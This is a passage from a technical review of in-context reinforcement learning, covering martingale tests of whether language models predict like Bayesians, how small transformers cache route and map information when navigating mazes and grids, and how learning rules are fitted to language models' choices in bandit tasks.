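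GDPT learns from the rewards of the arms actually pulled, so its results are more informative. Its violations were clear in most settings but small in one, where it started from a record of 50 pulls that it had collected itself on a Bernoulli bandit. All five p-values in that setting were above 0.01, and they imply an average drift of at most about 5% of the standard deviation between continuations. Each combination of bandit and data source had only one starting record at a given length, so other records might give different results.

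### Simulating one reward or many

A model that predicts rewards can explore well only if it is used to predict a run of rewards rather than just the next one. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two coins. Coin A is fair. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. A model that predicts one flip gives both coins a 50% chance of heads. If it predicts a long run of flips, it generates a mix of heads and tails for coin A but only one outcome for coin B, which shows that a single flip of coin B would reveal how it always lands.

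Suppose the aim is to get as many heads as possible in ten flips. Flipping coin A throughout yields 5 on average. Flipping coin B first, and switching to A if B lands tails, yields 7.25.

The same distinction affects Thompson sampling with a reward predictor. If the model's uncertainty about an arm's average reward has variance $\sigma^2$ and the reward noise has variance $\tau^2$, a single simulated reward has variance $\sigma^2 + \tau^2$, and only the $\sigma^2$ part shrinks with experience. The average reward over a long simulated run has variance close to $\sigma^2$, so it works as a draw from the posterior.

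An agent that simulates only one reward per arm therefore never stops exploring. Suppose it has learned that one arm's rewards average 0.5 with a noise variance of 1, and that the other arm's reward is always 0. It will still choose the worse arm 31% of the time, however much data it collects, and lose an average of about 0.15 per pull. Mittal and colleagues prove that regret can grow in proportion to time in such cases. In their experiments with two arms and 100 pulls, simulating many rewards reduced regret by up to 60%.

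This doesn't affect a decision-pretrained transformer, which predicts the best action directly and needs no simulated rewards. The martingale property matters in practice for a model that simulates long runs, because drift in its predictions will distort the estimated average.

Mittal and colleagues also show why order-invariant networks can fail the martingale test. Suppose a model gives each of the first two outcomes a 2/3 chance of being 1, then sets the probability that the third is 0 to the average of the first two outcomes, so their order doesn't matter. The test requires that, after the first outcome, the model's prediction for the second equal its expected prediction for the third. But if the first outcome is 1, the model gives the second a 1/3 chance of being 0, and the third an expected 5/6 chance.

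### Language models and coin flips

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used martingale tests before Chen and colleagues did. They gave language models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-4, sequences of random outcomes to continue. After 50 coin flips, continuations of 25 flips mostly stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian model, though GPT-4's did not for two of the three coins. Violations were more common in continuations of 100 flips. Most models clearly failed the tests on Gaussian numbers, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short statements about patients' symptoms and diseases.

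Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They focus on short continuations because, as they acknowledge, rare mistakes become likely in long ones. A model with a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one within 100 steps.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) give a more favourable account in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. All the models they tested initially favoured heads, and stating that the coin was biased had little effect on the predictions of the versions without instruction tuning. With more example flips, the models' predictions moved toward the true rate. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to bad priors rather than bad updating.

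To examine the updating itself, they used 100 flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. They fitted a Bayesian rule that forgets, in which $\alpha$ and $\beta$ count heads and tails:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + \mathbb{1}[\text{heads}], \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + \mathbb{1}[\text{tails}].$$

Ordinary Bayesian updating has $\gamma = 1$. The fitted values ranged from 0.31 for an instruction-tuned Gemma-2 model to 0.91 for an instruction-tuned Mistral. The total weight of all past flips approaches $1/(1-\gamma)$, so these models in effect used between about 1.4 and 11 flips. This is a large departure from the posterior for a fixed coin, although Gupta and colleagues describe the discount as slight. Discounting older flips could be sensible for a coin that changes, as this one did, so the experiment can't distinguish faulty updating from updating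 based on a different model of the coin.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, argue that the size of a violation matters more than its existence. They measure size as the extra bits needed to encode each outcome using the model's predictions instead of the Bayesian ones. After 256 binary outcomes, the excess was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 0.011 for the 14-billion version. Their predicted probabilities were off by an average of about 4 and 3 percentage points, respectively. With four possible outcomes instead of two, the excess rose to 0.039 and 0.022 bits.

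With that many examples, predicting the observed frequencies gives almost the same answers as Bayes' rule, so a close match is weak evidence for either. Short records are more informative. After a single example with four possible outcomes, the observed frequencies give the other three outcomes zero probability, but the models gave them some. The models' predictions, averaged over orderings when there were several examples, were much closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the observed frequencies.

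Chlon and colleagues also tested whether the 7-billion-parameter model used its internal record of the counts. They copied the activity carrying this record from one prompt into another with different counts. This restored about 85% to 88% of the difference between the two prompts' predictions, while copying random directions restored essentially none. The model therefore uses the counts, but both a Bayesian predictor and one based on frequencies would do so.

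Larger models' predictions are not always closer to the posterior. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, a series of coin flips, one per conversational turn. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones were often more confident in heads or tails than the flips justified. In another task, the models inferred a user's type from film ratings and predicted that user's rating of a new film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their rating predictions did not reliably improve as much. A model can therefore infer much of what the posterior would contain and still not use it correctly in its next prediction.

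## Storing partial computations in memory tokens

A few counts and sums capture what is useful in a record of bandit choices or coin flips. A record of movement through a maze has more structure, because one step can continue another, and reaching a goal requires joining steps into a route. A transformer can store partial results of this work in its context tokens, the internal vectors that each hold one recorded step. Fang and Rajan argue that their trained transformer navigates this way, reading the stored results when it must choose an action.

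### Grids, mazes and unfamiliar codes

The network has three layers and was trained with decision pretraining, where the query is the state in which the network has to choose an action. Some environments were 5-by-5 gridworlds. Others were branching mazes with up to 127 states, the number in a seven-level binary tree.

In the tests, every location had a sensory code that did not appear in training, so the network had to infer from the record which codes belonged to neighbouring locations. Fang and Rajan found that the network's internal vectors came to reflect the layout of the current environment. The vectors for environments with different codes also aligned, which lets a later layer apply the same rule to all of them.

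Once the record contained a single visit to the reward, the network earned close to the best possible return. Tabular Q-learning and a deep Q-network, which estimates action values with a neural network, needed more experience. Suppose a reward lies six moves from the start and all action values begin at zero. When a tabular learner first reaches the reward, only the value of the sixth move changes. If it repeats the route, the first move gets a nonzero value only on the sixth run. The comparison does not rule out TD updates inside the forward pass, because replaying stored experience shortens this delay and a transformer processes its whole record in every layer.

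Fang and Rajan also tested whether the network would take shortcuts, more direct routes than any in its record. It did so in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% by chance. A learner that keeps a separate entry for every state could not do this reliably, whether it estimates values or plans, because it has no information about moves missing from its record. The network must have used some information about how grids are laid out.

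### Looking for values and for a search

An agent that chooses by value needs values wherever it has a choice to make. Fang and Rajan looked for them with decoders trained to read state values from the network's internal vectors. In the gridworlds, the decoded values reflected geometry. If a reward of 1 lies at $(x_g, y_g)$ and nothing blocks the way, the value of any other square is

$$v(x,y) = \gamma^{\,d-1}, \qquad d = |x - x_g| + |y - y_g| .$$

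A decoder can therefore recover approximate values from a network that represents only positions. In the mazes, the decoded values faded within two or three steps of the reward, even though the root of a seven-level maze is six moves from the deepest states.

TD in a shallow network would produce a similar pattern, because three layers of the linear-attention construction would give nonzero values only to states within three moves of the reward. But the network also chose well from further away, where those values would still be zero, so TD could be at most part of its method. Linear decoders can miss values that the network stores nonlinearly, so failure to decode distant values is weaker evidence than success would have been.

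A model-based planner could search for a route when it has to act instead of relying on stored values. If the route runs from A through B and C to the reward, the search has to read the recorded steps that join them. Fang and Rajan tested whether the transformer does this. They used attribution, which estimates how much each context token contributes to the chosen action, and lesions that blocked attention to selected tokens. The tokens on the path between the current state and the goal were not needed at decision time.

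This is good evidence that the query doesn't carry out a step-by-step search. The network may still have used those steps, because other context tokens could have read them in an earlier layer and stored the result.

### An angle in the grid, a tag in the maze

For gridworlds, Fang and Rajan propose that the network builds a map from the record and then computes the angle from the current position to the goal:

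$$\theta = \operatorname{atan2}(y_g - y,\; x_g - x),$$

where atan2 gives the direction of the goal from the two differences. From $(1,1)$ with the goal at $(4,2)$, the angle is about 18 degrees, so the agent should go right. The calculation uses only the two end points, which fits the lesion results, and it works across squares that the agent has never crossed, which explains the shortcuts. The map has to come first. The query can compare two positions only after earlier processing has placed both in the same coordinates.

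An angle is a poor guide in a branching maze, where two neighbouring dead ends may be many moves apart. For such mazes, Fang and Rajan propose that the network tags the context tokens on the route from the root to the reward. Suppose the root leads to junctions 2 and 3, junction 2 leads to 4 and 5, and the reward is at 5. The network can first tag the token for the step from 2 to 5, because that step brought the reward. It then tags the token for the step from the root to 2, because that step ends where the tagged one begins, so the tags spread outward from the reward.

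An agent at the root now needs to read only the tag on the step to 2, so blocking attention to the step from 2 to 5 should do little harm. From junction 3, no tagged step leads onward, and the right move is back towards the root. A tree has only one route between any two places, so this rule always gives the shortest path.

Each layer reads the previous layer's output, so a tag that the query reads in the third layer must be in the context token by the end of the second. If each layer extended the tagged route by one step, the first two layers would cover only three of the six moves in the deepest mazes, counting the move that reached the reward. The network must therefore either extend the route faster or already represent where each state is in the tree. With that representation, it could check directly whether a state is on the route by comparing the state's position in the tree with the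 reward's.

Both strategies suit the tasks unusually well. The angle gives the best move only where nothing blocks the way, and a single tagged route is enough only where there are no loops. A network trained on grids with walls, or on mazes with several routes to each place, might therefore learn a different strategy. Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the study or a replication of it, but several other groups have looked for stored routes and maps in trained networks.

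### Routes stored in a six-layer network

The most detailed parallel comes from Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*. They trained a six-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer, on 150,000 random binary trees of 16 nodes. The input lists a tree's links, then a goal and the root, and the network must output the route from root to goal. The trained network gave the exact route for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

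The first layer copies the name of each link's parent into the token for its child. A linear decoder could barely identify the link from the child's token before this layer, but could do so with essentially perfect accuracy after it. Each later layer finds the link that ends at the current node and copies that link's parent into the final token. The network climbs from the goal one link per layer, up to five links.

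To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on another tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the head's output encodes only that node, the swap should change nothing. For routes of up to five links, the network performed nearly as well after the swap.

Longer routes need more climbing steps than the network's layers allow at the final token. The network therefore also climbs from several other nodes at once and stores the partial routes in tokens whose own content is no longer useful, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. The final token then combines the partial routes that overlap. A decoder recovered the stored routes with an F1 score of 93%, a measure that accounts for both missed and false detections.

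Replacing the register contents with those from another tree had no effect on routes of up to four links and little effect at five, but clearly changed the output on longer ones. This selective effect would be expected if the network uses the stored routes as proposed. The network kept some ability on long routes because it also had a fallback rule that favours children with further branches.

Both networks work backwards from the goal, and *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) explains why. A node in a tree has one parent but may have several children, so going from goal to root requires no choices, while going from root to goal requires finding the reverse route first. Brinkmann and colleagues gave their network the complete tree and the goal, whereas Fang and Rajan's network had to find the layout and the reward in a record of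 experience.

Networks can also extend stored routes by more than one link per layer. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found that transformers trained on graphs store, at each node, the set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets, so the distance they cover can grow exponentially with depth. Fang and Rajan's deepest mazes take six moves. Starting from one tagged step, two layers would cover only four steps if each doubled the tagged stretch, but nine if each tripled it, which is the limit that Ye and colleagues proved for connectivity.

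*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) puts a similar idea in formal terms. The token for each link holds an entry for every possible goal, and one attention head adds up the entries for the current goal $g$. For each node $v$ that the search could visit next, the total $F_v$ satisfies

$$F_v > 0 \iff \operatorname{dist}(v, g) \le r,$$

where $r$ is the distance that the stored entries cover. A second head lists the available next nodes and a third marks those already visited. The search can then choose a promising node without tracing the route to the goal again. This construction shows that cached tags can guide a search, but it is no evidence that Fang and Rajan's network uses the same entries.

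### Distance maps in an agent trained by reward

In *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments*, Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues (2020) trained agents by reward, without optimal actions as labels. One task used photographs from Google StreetView. In each episode the agent entered a new neighbourhood with five intersections and had 200 steps to reach as many goals as possible, with a new starting point and goal after each success. In a city absent from training, it reached 28.7 goals per episode. Earlier agents that also stored past steps, but had no comparable way to process them, reached at most 14.5. After 10 to 15 goals in a new neighbourhood, the agent's routes were close to the shortest possible.

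The agent stores each transition in a separate memory slot. To choose an action, it attaches the goal to every slot and applies the same attention layer to all the slots several times. It adds the current state only after these repetitions, and a small network turns the result into an action.

Ritter and colleagues froze a trained agent and replaced its action output with a decoder that estimated the distance from any state to the goal. After one round of attention, the decoder was accurate only for states near the goal. Each further round, up to the sixth, extended the accurate region outward, although training had used four rounds. Value iteration, the backward calculation in UCB-VI, spreads values outward from the reward in the same way. If all values start at zero, only states within $k$ moves of the reward have nonzero values after $k$ rounds.

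More rounds also improved behaviour. Agents with two rounds did about as well as those with four in neighbourhoods of the size used in training, but fell further behind in larger ones with seven or nine intersections. The decoder alone shows only that the distance information is present, but the two results together suggest that the agents use the extra rounds for useful planning.

Given this result, Fang and Rajan's lesions are much stronger evidence against a search at decision time than against planning in a wider sense that includes work done in advance. In Ritter and colleagues' agent, the slots hold information about the distance to the goal before the current state enters the calculation. The last stage can look up an answer without following the route, but the earlier rounds have done something very like planning. A maze network that tags the route from root to reward has likewise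 used the transitions to identify which steps lead to the goal, and we could reasonably call that model-based planning done in advance.

Ritter and colleagues made this outcome more likely by withholding the current state from the attention rounds, in the hope that a value map would form. An ordinary transformer doesn't withhold it. Their decoder was also a nonlinear network the same size as the agent's action network, so it may have recovered distances that a linear decoder would miss. The nonlinear decoder and the greater number of attention rounds could help explain why they found distance information far from the goal and Fang and Rajan did not.

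Attention to the steps of a route may also be low simply because the network's weights already store the layout. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) examined path-planning transformers and found that in a one-layer network trained by Q-learning, over 95% of the attention went to the target node. The output was in effect a function of the current and target nodes, which suggests that the weights stored the graph. Fang and Rajan's new sensory codes prevent the network from memorising specific environments, but its weights can still store the general shape of a 5-by-5 grid.

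### Memory tokens by design, and memory outside them

Some researchers build storage into the network. *Memo* (Gunshi Gupta, Yadav and colleagues, 2025; not the Gupta of the coin-flip study) trains transformers with reinforcement learning and inserts summary tokens into the input at regular intervals for later steps to use. On a gridworld benchmark for meta-reinforcement learning and an indoor object-finding task, its agents outperformed transformers that kept a long raw context, while using less computation and storage.

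In the Q-learning transformer of Anand and colleagues, information passes from one step to the next only through memory vectors, one for each action. Researchers who want to know what the agent has learned from its past can therefore search only those vectors, whereas in Fang and Rajan's network any context token might hold a cached result.

An agent can store information in its surroundings. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) describes an agent that had to remember a cue while its context held only five tokens. It waited for a different number of steps depending on the cue, so it could later identify the cue from the time signal in its inputs. When the researchers removed all position signals and cut the context to three tokens, the agent took a different path for each cue and could recover the cue from its latest observations. Lesioning only the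 tokens recorded at the time of the cue would miss both methods.

### Training data and the kind of map

Whether a transformer forms a reusable map seems to depend on what it learns to predict. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer GPT-2 networks from scratch on four-by-four grids whose squares had new random names each time. One network learned to continue random walks, while others saw a walk and had to produce the shortest path between two squares.

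By layer 8, the random-walk network had formed a map, and a linear decoder could explain about 93% of the variance in the squares' coordinates. Baumgartner and colleagues then set the internal vectors of all past direction words ("NORTH", "EAST") to zero at the input to one layer at a time, and tested whether the network could complete loops of four to twelve moves. Accuracy was near zero when they did this in early layers and 100% from layer 8 on. By that depth, the network had moved the information needed to complete the loops from the direction words into other tokens.

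The network needed only its first two layers for loops of two moves, where the agent just has to step back. It also relied on stepping back when its record was short, but changed method as the record grew, which a single average accuracy would have hidden. Its accuracy at predicting a valid next step was 100% after two or three steps, fell to 71% after about 11, and rose above 96% after 30.

When Baumgartner and colleagues erased the direction words in later and later layers, the shortest-path networks recovered only gradually and stayed dependent on those words throughout. One of them was perfect on its training task but found only 3.6% of the straight routes across a five-by-five grid. Like Fang and Rajan's networks, the shortest-path networks learned from optimal behaviour, but they did not form a comparable map, so optimal labels alone do not determine which strategy a network learns.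 The range of records and environments probably matters too, but the two studies differ in too many respects to isolate the cause.

In the random-walk experiment, a network trained only to continue walks formed a map and used it to complete loops. This result also counts against a broad claim by Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues in *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, that ordinary transformers trained on next-token prediction learn no explicit world model that can be queried flexibly, and cannot plan or navigate. But Baumgartner and colleagues did not ask their network to plan shortest routes, so Dedieu and colleagues could still be right that a next-token predictor needs extra machinery for planning. Dedieu and colleagues also used harder environments, in which different places could look the same.

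Earlier maze studies suggest the same thing as the random-walk result. According to the summary in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), researchers could read a maze's connections from the vector of a single token, and found attention heads that followed the links between neighbouring squares.

*One Model, Two Roles* (2026) tested another maze solver, a recurrent (looped) transformer, on 1,000 mazes. When one lesion restricted part of the computation to local attention, the model completely solved only 1.6% of the mazes, although access to neighbouring squares still helped it label individual squares. This shows how much can depend on long-range attention while a solution is forming. Blocking the exchanges that build a stored result is therefore a very different test from blocking the network's final lookup, as a decision-time lesion does.

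### Stored for later use, or useful already

A context token may contain information that helps a later decision even if the network didn't compute it for that purpose. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two explanations. Under pre-caching, the network computes features that are of no use at the current position in order to help at a later one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that help at the current position also happen to help later.

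Storing a route tag looks like pre-caching, since marking an old step as on the way to the reward helps mainly a later query. A map is harder to classify because the random-walk network also has to predict the next valid move at each position, and information about the current location is immediately useful for that.

The 2024 study built an artificial task that a transformer could solve only by pre-caching, then looked for the same behaviour in models of natural language. Small models such as GPT-2 showed little of it. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined Gemma 2, a newer language model, by training linear maps to predict words up to five positions further ahead. These maps relied less on features that looked more pre-cached. Most of the model's apparent look-ahead seemed to come from features that were useful for predicting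 the next word anyway.

How much a transformer prepares for later steps depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information the computation before the first output token carried about later ones. The amount was comparatively large in models trained to find paths, but it declined steadily with distance in models trained on strings from an artificial grammar. A network has more reason to prepare several moves in advance when a wrong first move can lead to a dead end. Ordinary text seldom requires such strict preparation, so caching in small navigation networks gives little reason to expect the same mechanism when a language model learns from rewards in its prompt.

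## Inferring a learning rule from a language model's choices

Many widely used language models are available only through an interface that returns text, so outside researchers cannot examine their internal vectors. They can still give such a model a bandit task, record its choices and rewards, and look for a learning rule that would have produced the same choices. Psychologists have long done this with people and animals.

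### How the fitting works

The usual starting point is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which is the TD update for a task with no next state. After option $a$ brings a reward $r$, its value changes by $\alpha[r - V(a)]$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A softmax then turns the values into choice probabilities:

$$p(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta V(a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta V(b))}.$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how closely the choices follow the values. At $\beta = 0$ every option is equally likely, and at a very high $\beta$ the choice is almost always the option with the highest value.

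A common extension uses one learning rate for rewards above the current value and another for rewards below it. If these rates are 0.4 and 0.1 respectively and the current value is 0.5, a reward of 1 would raise the value to 0.7, while a reward of 0 would lower it only to 0.45.

Suppose a language model chooses option A three times in a row, receiving a reward of 1 the first time and 0 the second. If both options start at 0.5 and $\beta$ is 5, the two-rate rule gives the three choices probabilities of 0.5, 0.73 and 0.66, whose product is 0.24. With a single rate of 0.4, A's value falls to 0.42 after the second choice, and the product is 0.15. The two-rate rule therefore fits these choices better. A computer does the same calculation for the whole record and searches for the parameters that make the choices most likely.

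Extra parameters never make this fit worse, so researchers need to penalize them. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is $k\ln N - 2\ln L$, where $k$ is the number of parameters, $N$ is the number of choices and $L$ is the highest probability the rule can give those choices. A lower BIC is better. With 96 choices, an additional parameter is worth including only if it makes the observed choices at least about ten times as likely. Cross-validation instead tests each rule on choices left out of the fitting.

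Researchers also check parameter recovery by simulating choices with known parameters and testing whether fitting the model recovers them. Recovery can fail when there are few choices to fit. For example, after one update from equal values, the choice probabilities depend only on the product of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so a learning rate of 0.4 with $\beta = 5$ gives the same probabilities as 0.2 with $\beta = 10$. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, 100 simulated learners made 300 choices each, and recovery was good, with an average exploration bonus of 0.879 estimated as 0.872.

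Model recovery is the same check for whole rules, and tests whether the comparison picks the rule that generated the data. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) reports that recovery was reliable in a simple perceptual task when the noise in the choices was low to moderate.

### Findings from 2022 to 2024

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) brought this approach to language models, using regressions rather than a fitted learning rule. In its bandit task, GPT-3 saw four results from two options and then made either one or six choices. People try the less familiar option more often when they have six choices left, because they can still use what they learn. GPT-3 did not do this, and tended to choose the option it had seen more often, even without a good reason. Binz and Schulz suspect that this tendency comes partly from next-word training, since a phrase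 that has just appeared in a text is likely to appear again. GPT-3 still had a lower average regret than people, 2.72 against 3.24.

GPT-3 also performed the two-step task, and its choices after rare transitions showed the model-based signature. As with the recurrent agents, a latent-state strategy could produce the same pattern.

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024, *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*) fitted the two-rate rule to Claude v1.3's choices. The model visited four imaginary casinos 24 times each, and each casino had two slot machines that paid out 25% or 75% of the time. Over 50 runs, the average learning rate was 0.87 for good news and 0.10 for bad. A learner with these rates that kept playing a 25% machine would come to value it, on average, at 74% of the prize, and a 75% machine at 96%. It would still prefer the better machine, but the difference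 in value would be much smaller than the difference in payouts.

The asymmetry depended on how the prompt presented the results. When the prompt also gave the result of the machine Claude had not chosen, the pattern reversed for that machine, and bad news counted for more than good. Two learning rates, one for results that confirmed the choice and one for results that contradicted it, fitted better than four separate rates. When the prompt said that "someone else played" on some visits, a single rate was enough for the results of those visits, while Claude's own choices still gave rates of 0.35 and 0.08.

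Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, examined a different bias. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral on five bandit tasks in which the options came in fixed groups, mostly pairs. After training, the models chose between options from different groups. Hayes and colleagues replaced the reward in the learning rule with a mixture,

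$$(1-\omega)\,x^{\text{abs}} + \omega\,x^{\text{rel}},$$

where $x^{\text{abs}}$ places the reward on a scale from the lowest to the highest seen so far, and $x^{\text{rel}}$ uses only the rewards on offer in that round. In a pair, the better reward therefore has a relative value of 1 and the worse one 0.

In one task, a machine paying about \$18 appeared with one paying \$15, and a machine paying \$21 appeared with one paying \$24. The rewards ranged from about \$12 to \$39, so \$18 and \$21 have absolute values of 0.22 and 0.33. But the \$18 machine usually paid more than the other machine in its pair, while the \$21 machine usually paid less. Any $\omega$ above 0.1 therefore makes the learner prefer the \$18 machine.

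The average fitted $\omega$ was 0.131 when the prompt only listed the rewards and 0.264 when it also stated how the rewards in each round compared. Adding those comparisons raised accuracy on the original groups from 74.6% to 81.5% but lowered it on the new combinations from 77.1% to 73.4%. The fits also gave learning rates of about 0.5 for confirming results and 0.17 for contradicting ones, and showed a bias towards the first option listed. If the options had equal values, that bias would make a model choose the first one 76% of the time.

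### Exploration in newer and reasoning models

Zhang and colleagues compared people with models that answer directly and with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought first. One task involved ten choices between two arms with fixed average rewards. The other involved 300 choices among four arms whose average rewards drifted during the task.

They did not fit a learning rate. A Bayesian learner with preset parameters turned each record into an estimated reward $Q$ and an uncertainty $S$ for every arm, and they fitted only the choice rule:

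$$p(a) \propto \exp\{\beta\,[\,Q(a) + \varphi S(a) + \rho\,\mathbb{1}(a\text{ was the last choice})\,]\}.$$

A low $\beta$ means more random exploration. A positive $\varphi$ favours uncertain arms, as UCB does, and $\rho$ is a bonus for repeating the last choice. The table gives the average estimates, with two standard algorithms for comparison.

| | $\beta$, two arms | $\varphi$, two arms | $\rho$, two arms | $\varphi$, four arms |
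|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | −0.26 | 0.59 | −7.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.27 | −0.22 | 0.52 | −4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3, asked to think aloud | 0.32 | 2.55 | 2.02 | −3.46 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 0.38 | 1.20 | 3.91 | −6.56 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 0.42 | 2.56 | 4.64 | −4.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 0.15 | 0.36 | 2.41 | −4.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high reasoning | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.24 | −2.93 |
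| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.59 | 3.61 | 4.72 | −2.46 |
| People | 0.44 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| UCB | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.60 | −9.98 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.22 | −1.84 | 0.80 | −13.18 |

In the two-armed task, $S$ is 3.0 for an arm pulled once and 1.6 for an arm pulled four times. If both arms have the same estimated reward, the arm pulled once therefore gets a bonus equivalent to about 1.6 points in people's choices and about 5.3 points in DeepSeek-R1's. Like GPT-3, newer models that answered directly lacked directed exploration, but models that reasoned first showed it. Changing the sampling temperature had no systematic effect, so the difference is unlikely to come from randomness in generating the answer.

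Adding the uncertainty and repetition terms also improved the predictions for reasoning models. In cross-validation, a rule based on value alone gave DeepSeek-R1's actual choices a typical probability of 70%, which rose to 82% with the added terms. For GPT-4o mini, the probability stayed at 68%.

The four-armed results are harder to interpret. Every language model had a negative $\varphi$, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a failure to explore uncertain arms effectively. But UCB also had a strongly negative $\varphi$, despite its uncertainty bonus. This is probably because the preset learner models rewards as drifting, so its uncertainty about an arm grows while the arm isn't pulled, whereas UCB treats average rewards as fixed and returns to neglected arms only slowly. The language models may also have treated the arms as fixed, rather than avoiding uncertainty. Both they and UCB tended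 to commit to particular arms early, with a peak around round 50.

Positive estimates can also be misleading. In a 300-round version of the two-armed task, a purely greedy algorithm with no uncertainty bonus had an estimated $\varphi$ of 3.25. Parameter recovery could not reveal these problems, because it used choices simulated from the fitted rule. Reasoning clearly helped in the four-armed task as measured by regret, which doesn't depend on the fit. Total regret was 1,532 for DeepSeek-R1, 3,599 for GPT-4o mini and 1,509 for people.

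Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, found much less flexible behaviour in GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek, which had to answer with a single letter, X or Y. Even when both arms gave a reward 25% of the time, the models chose the same arm on 80 or more of the 100 trials in at least 90% of the runs with the strictest sampling settings. They almost always started with X. The fitted learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22, and $\beta$ was almost exactly 5, the highest value the researchers allowed.

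Wang, Ward and Zhang attribute the rigidity to slow learning and near-deterministic choice, but their fitted rule is not deterministic enough to reproduce it. If X has a value of 0.25 and Y has never given a reward, $\beta = 5$ gives X a probability of only 78%. The rule would switch about one time in five, whereas DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of losses at the strictest settings. A higher limit on $\beta$ might fit better, as might a repetition term, which the researchers suggest testing.

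Studies also disagree about how quickly language models discount old results. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave five models and 120 people the Iowa gambling task, in which two of four card decks pay well at first but lose in the long run. All five models outscored people and had higher fitted "learning rates". In this study, however, the parameter, $A$, belongs to a decay rule,

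$$V(a) \leftarrow A\,V(a) + u,$$

where $u$ is the subjective value of the latest result, or 0 for decks not chosen. A high $A$ means a long memory, whereas a high Rescorla-Wagner rate means a short one. The high rates here and the low rates in the X-or-Y study therefore both suggest slow forgetting. By contrast, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, found that language models relied strongly on recent results. The tasks differ, so a single memory parameter may not carry over from one to another.

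It is unclear whether the two biases reported in 2024 persist. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wang, Ward and Zhang fitted separate learning rates for outcomes that were better or worse than expected, or a weight for relative value.

### Repetition, wording and rival rules

A habit of repeating choices can look like an asymmetric learning rate. Suppose a learner uses the same rate of 0.25 for good and bad news, has a $\beta$ of 5, and adds 0.2 to the value of whichever option it chose last. Starting from equal values of 0.5, it repeats its first choice with probability 0.84 after a reward of 1 and 0.59 after a reward of 0. A two-rate rule with the same $\beta$ but no repetition term needs a rate of 0.65 for good news to match the 0.84. It can't match the 0.59, because even a rate of 0 for bad news gives a probability of only 0.5. The best fit is therefore extremely optimistic, with a rate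 of 0.65 for good news and 0 for bad news.

The rules that Schubert and colleagues fitted to Claude had no term for a tendency to repeat choices. Such a tendency could account for part of the asymmetry and perhaps for its dependence on framing. A model that repeats its choice appears not to learn from good outcomes of the option it didn't choose, and the tendency might not arise when somebody else played the machine. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that another process might explain the fitted rates.

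They also trained small transformers by reward on similar bandits and found the same asymmetry, which they take as a sign that it may be a rational strategy. Such training should produce approximately Bayesian learners. If every chance of winning is equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian estimate of an arm's chance after $n$ pulls changes by

$$\frac{r - V}{n+3},$$

with the same rate for good and bad news. The asymmetry may therefore come from fitting constant rates to a learner whose rate shrinks, or from the way the network turns estimates into choices. It is weak evidence that the network updates its estimates asymmetrically.

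Unequal learning rates can look like a relative-value bias. Hayes and colleagues point out that a learner with a higher rate for results that confirm its choices tends to repeat those choices, which favours options that did well in their original pair. For this reason, their rule that used only absolute values reproduced some of the bias. The rule with relative values matched the size of the bias more closely, so repetition probably does not explain all of it.

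Many of the early experiments set the sampling temperature to zero, so the language model should always give the same answer to the same prompt. The fitted $\beta$ then can't measure randomness in the model's choices. Apparent randomness must come from details of the prompt that the rule leaves out, such as the letters naming the machines or the order of the results. Hayes and colleagues shuffled the order of the options on every trial and included a term for position to separate position bias from value. In the X-or-Y experiment, the first choice of X happened to be correct whenever the arms differed, which made the models look like faster learners.

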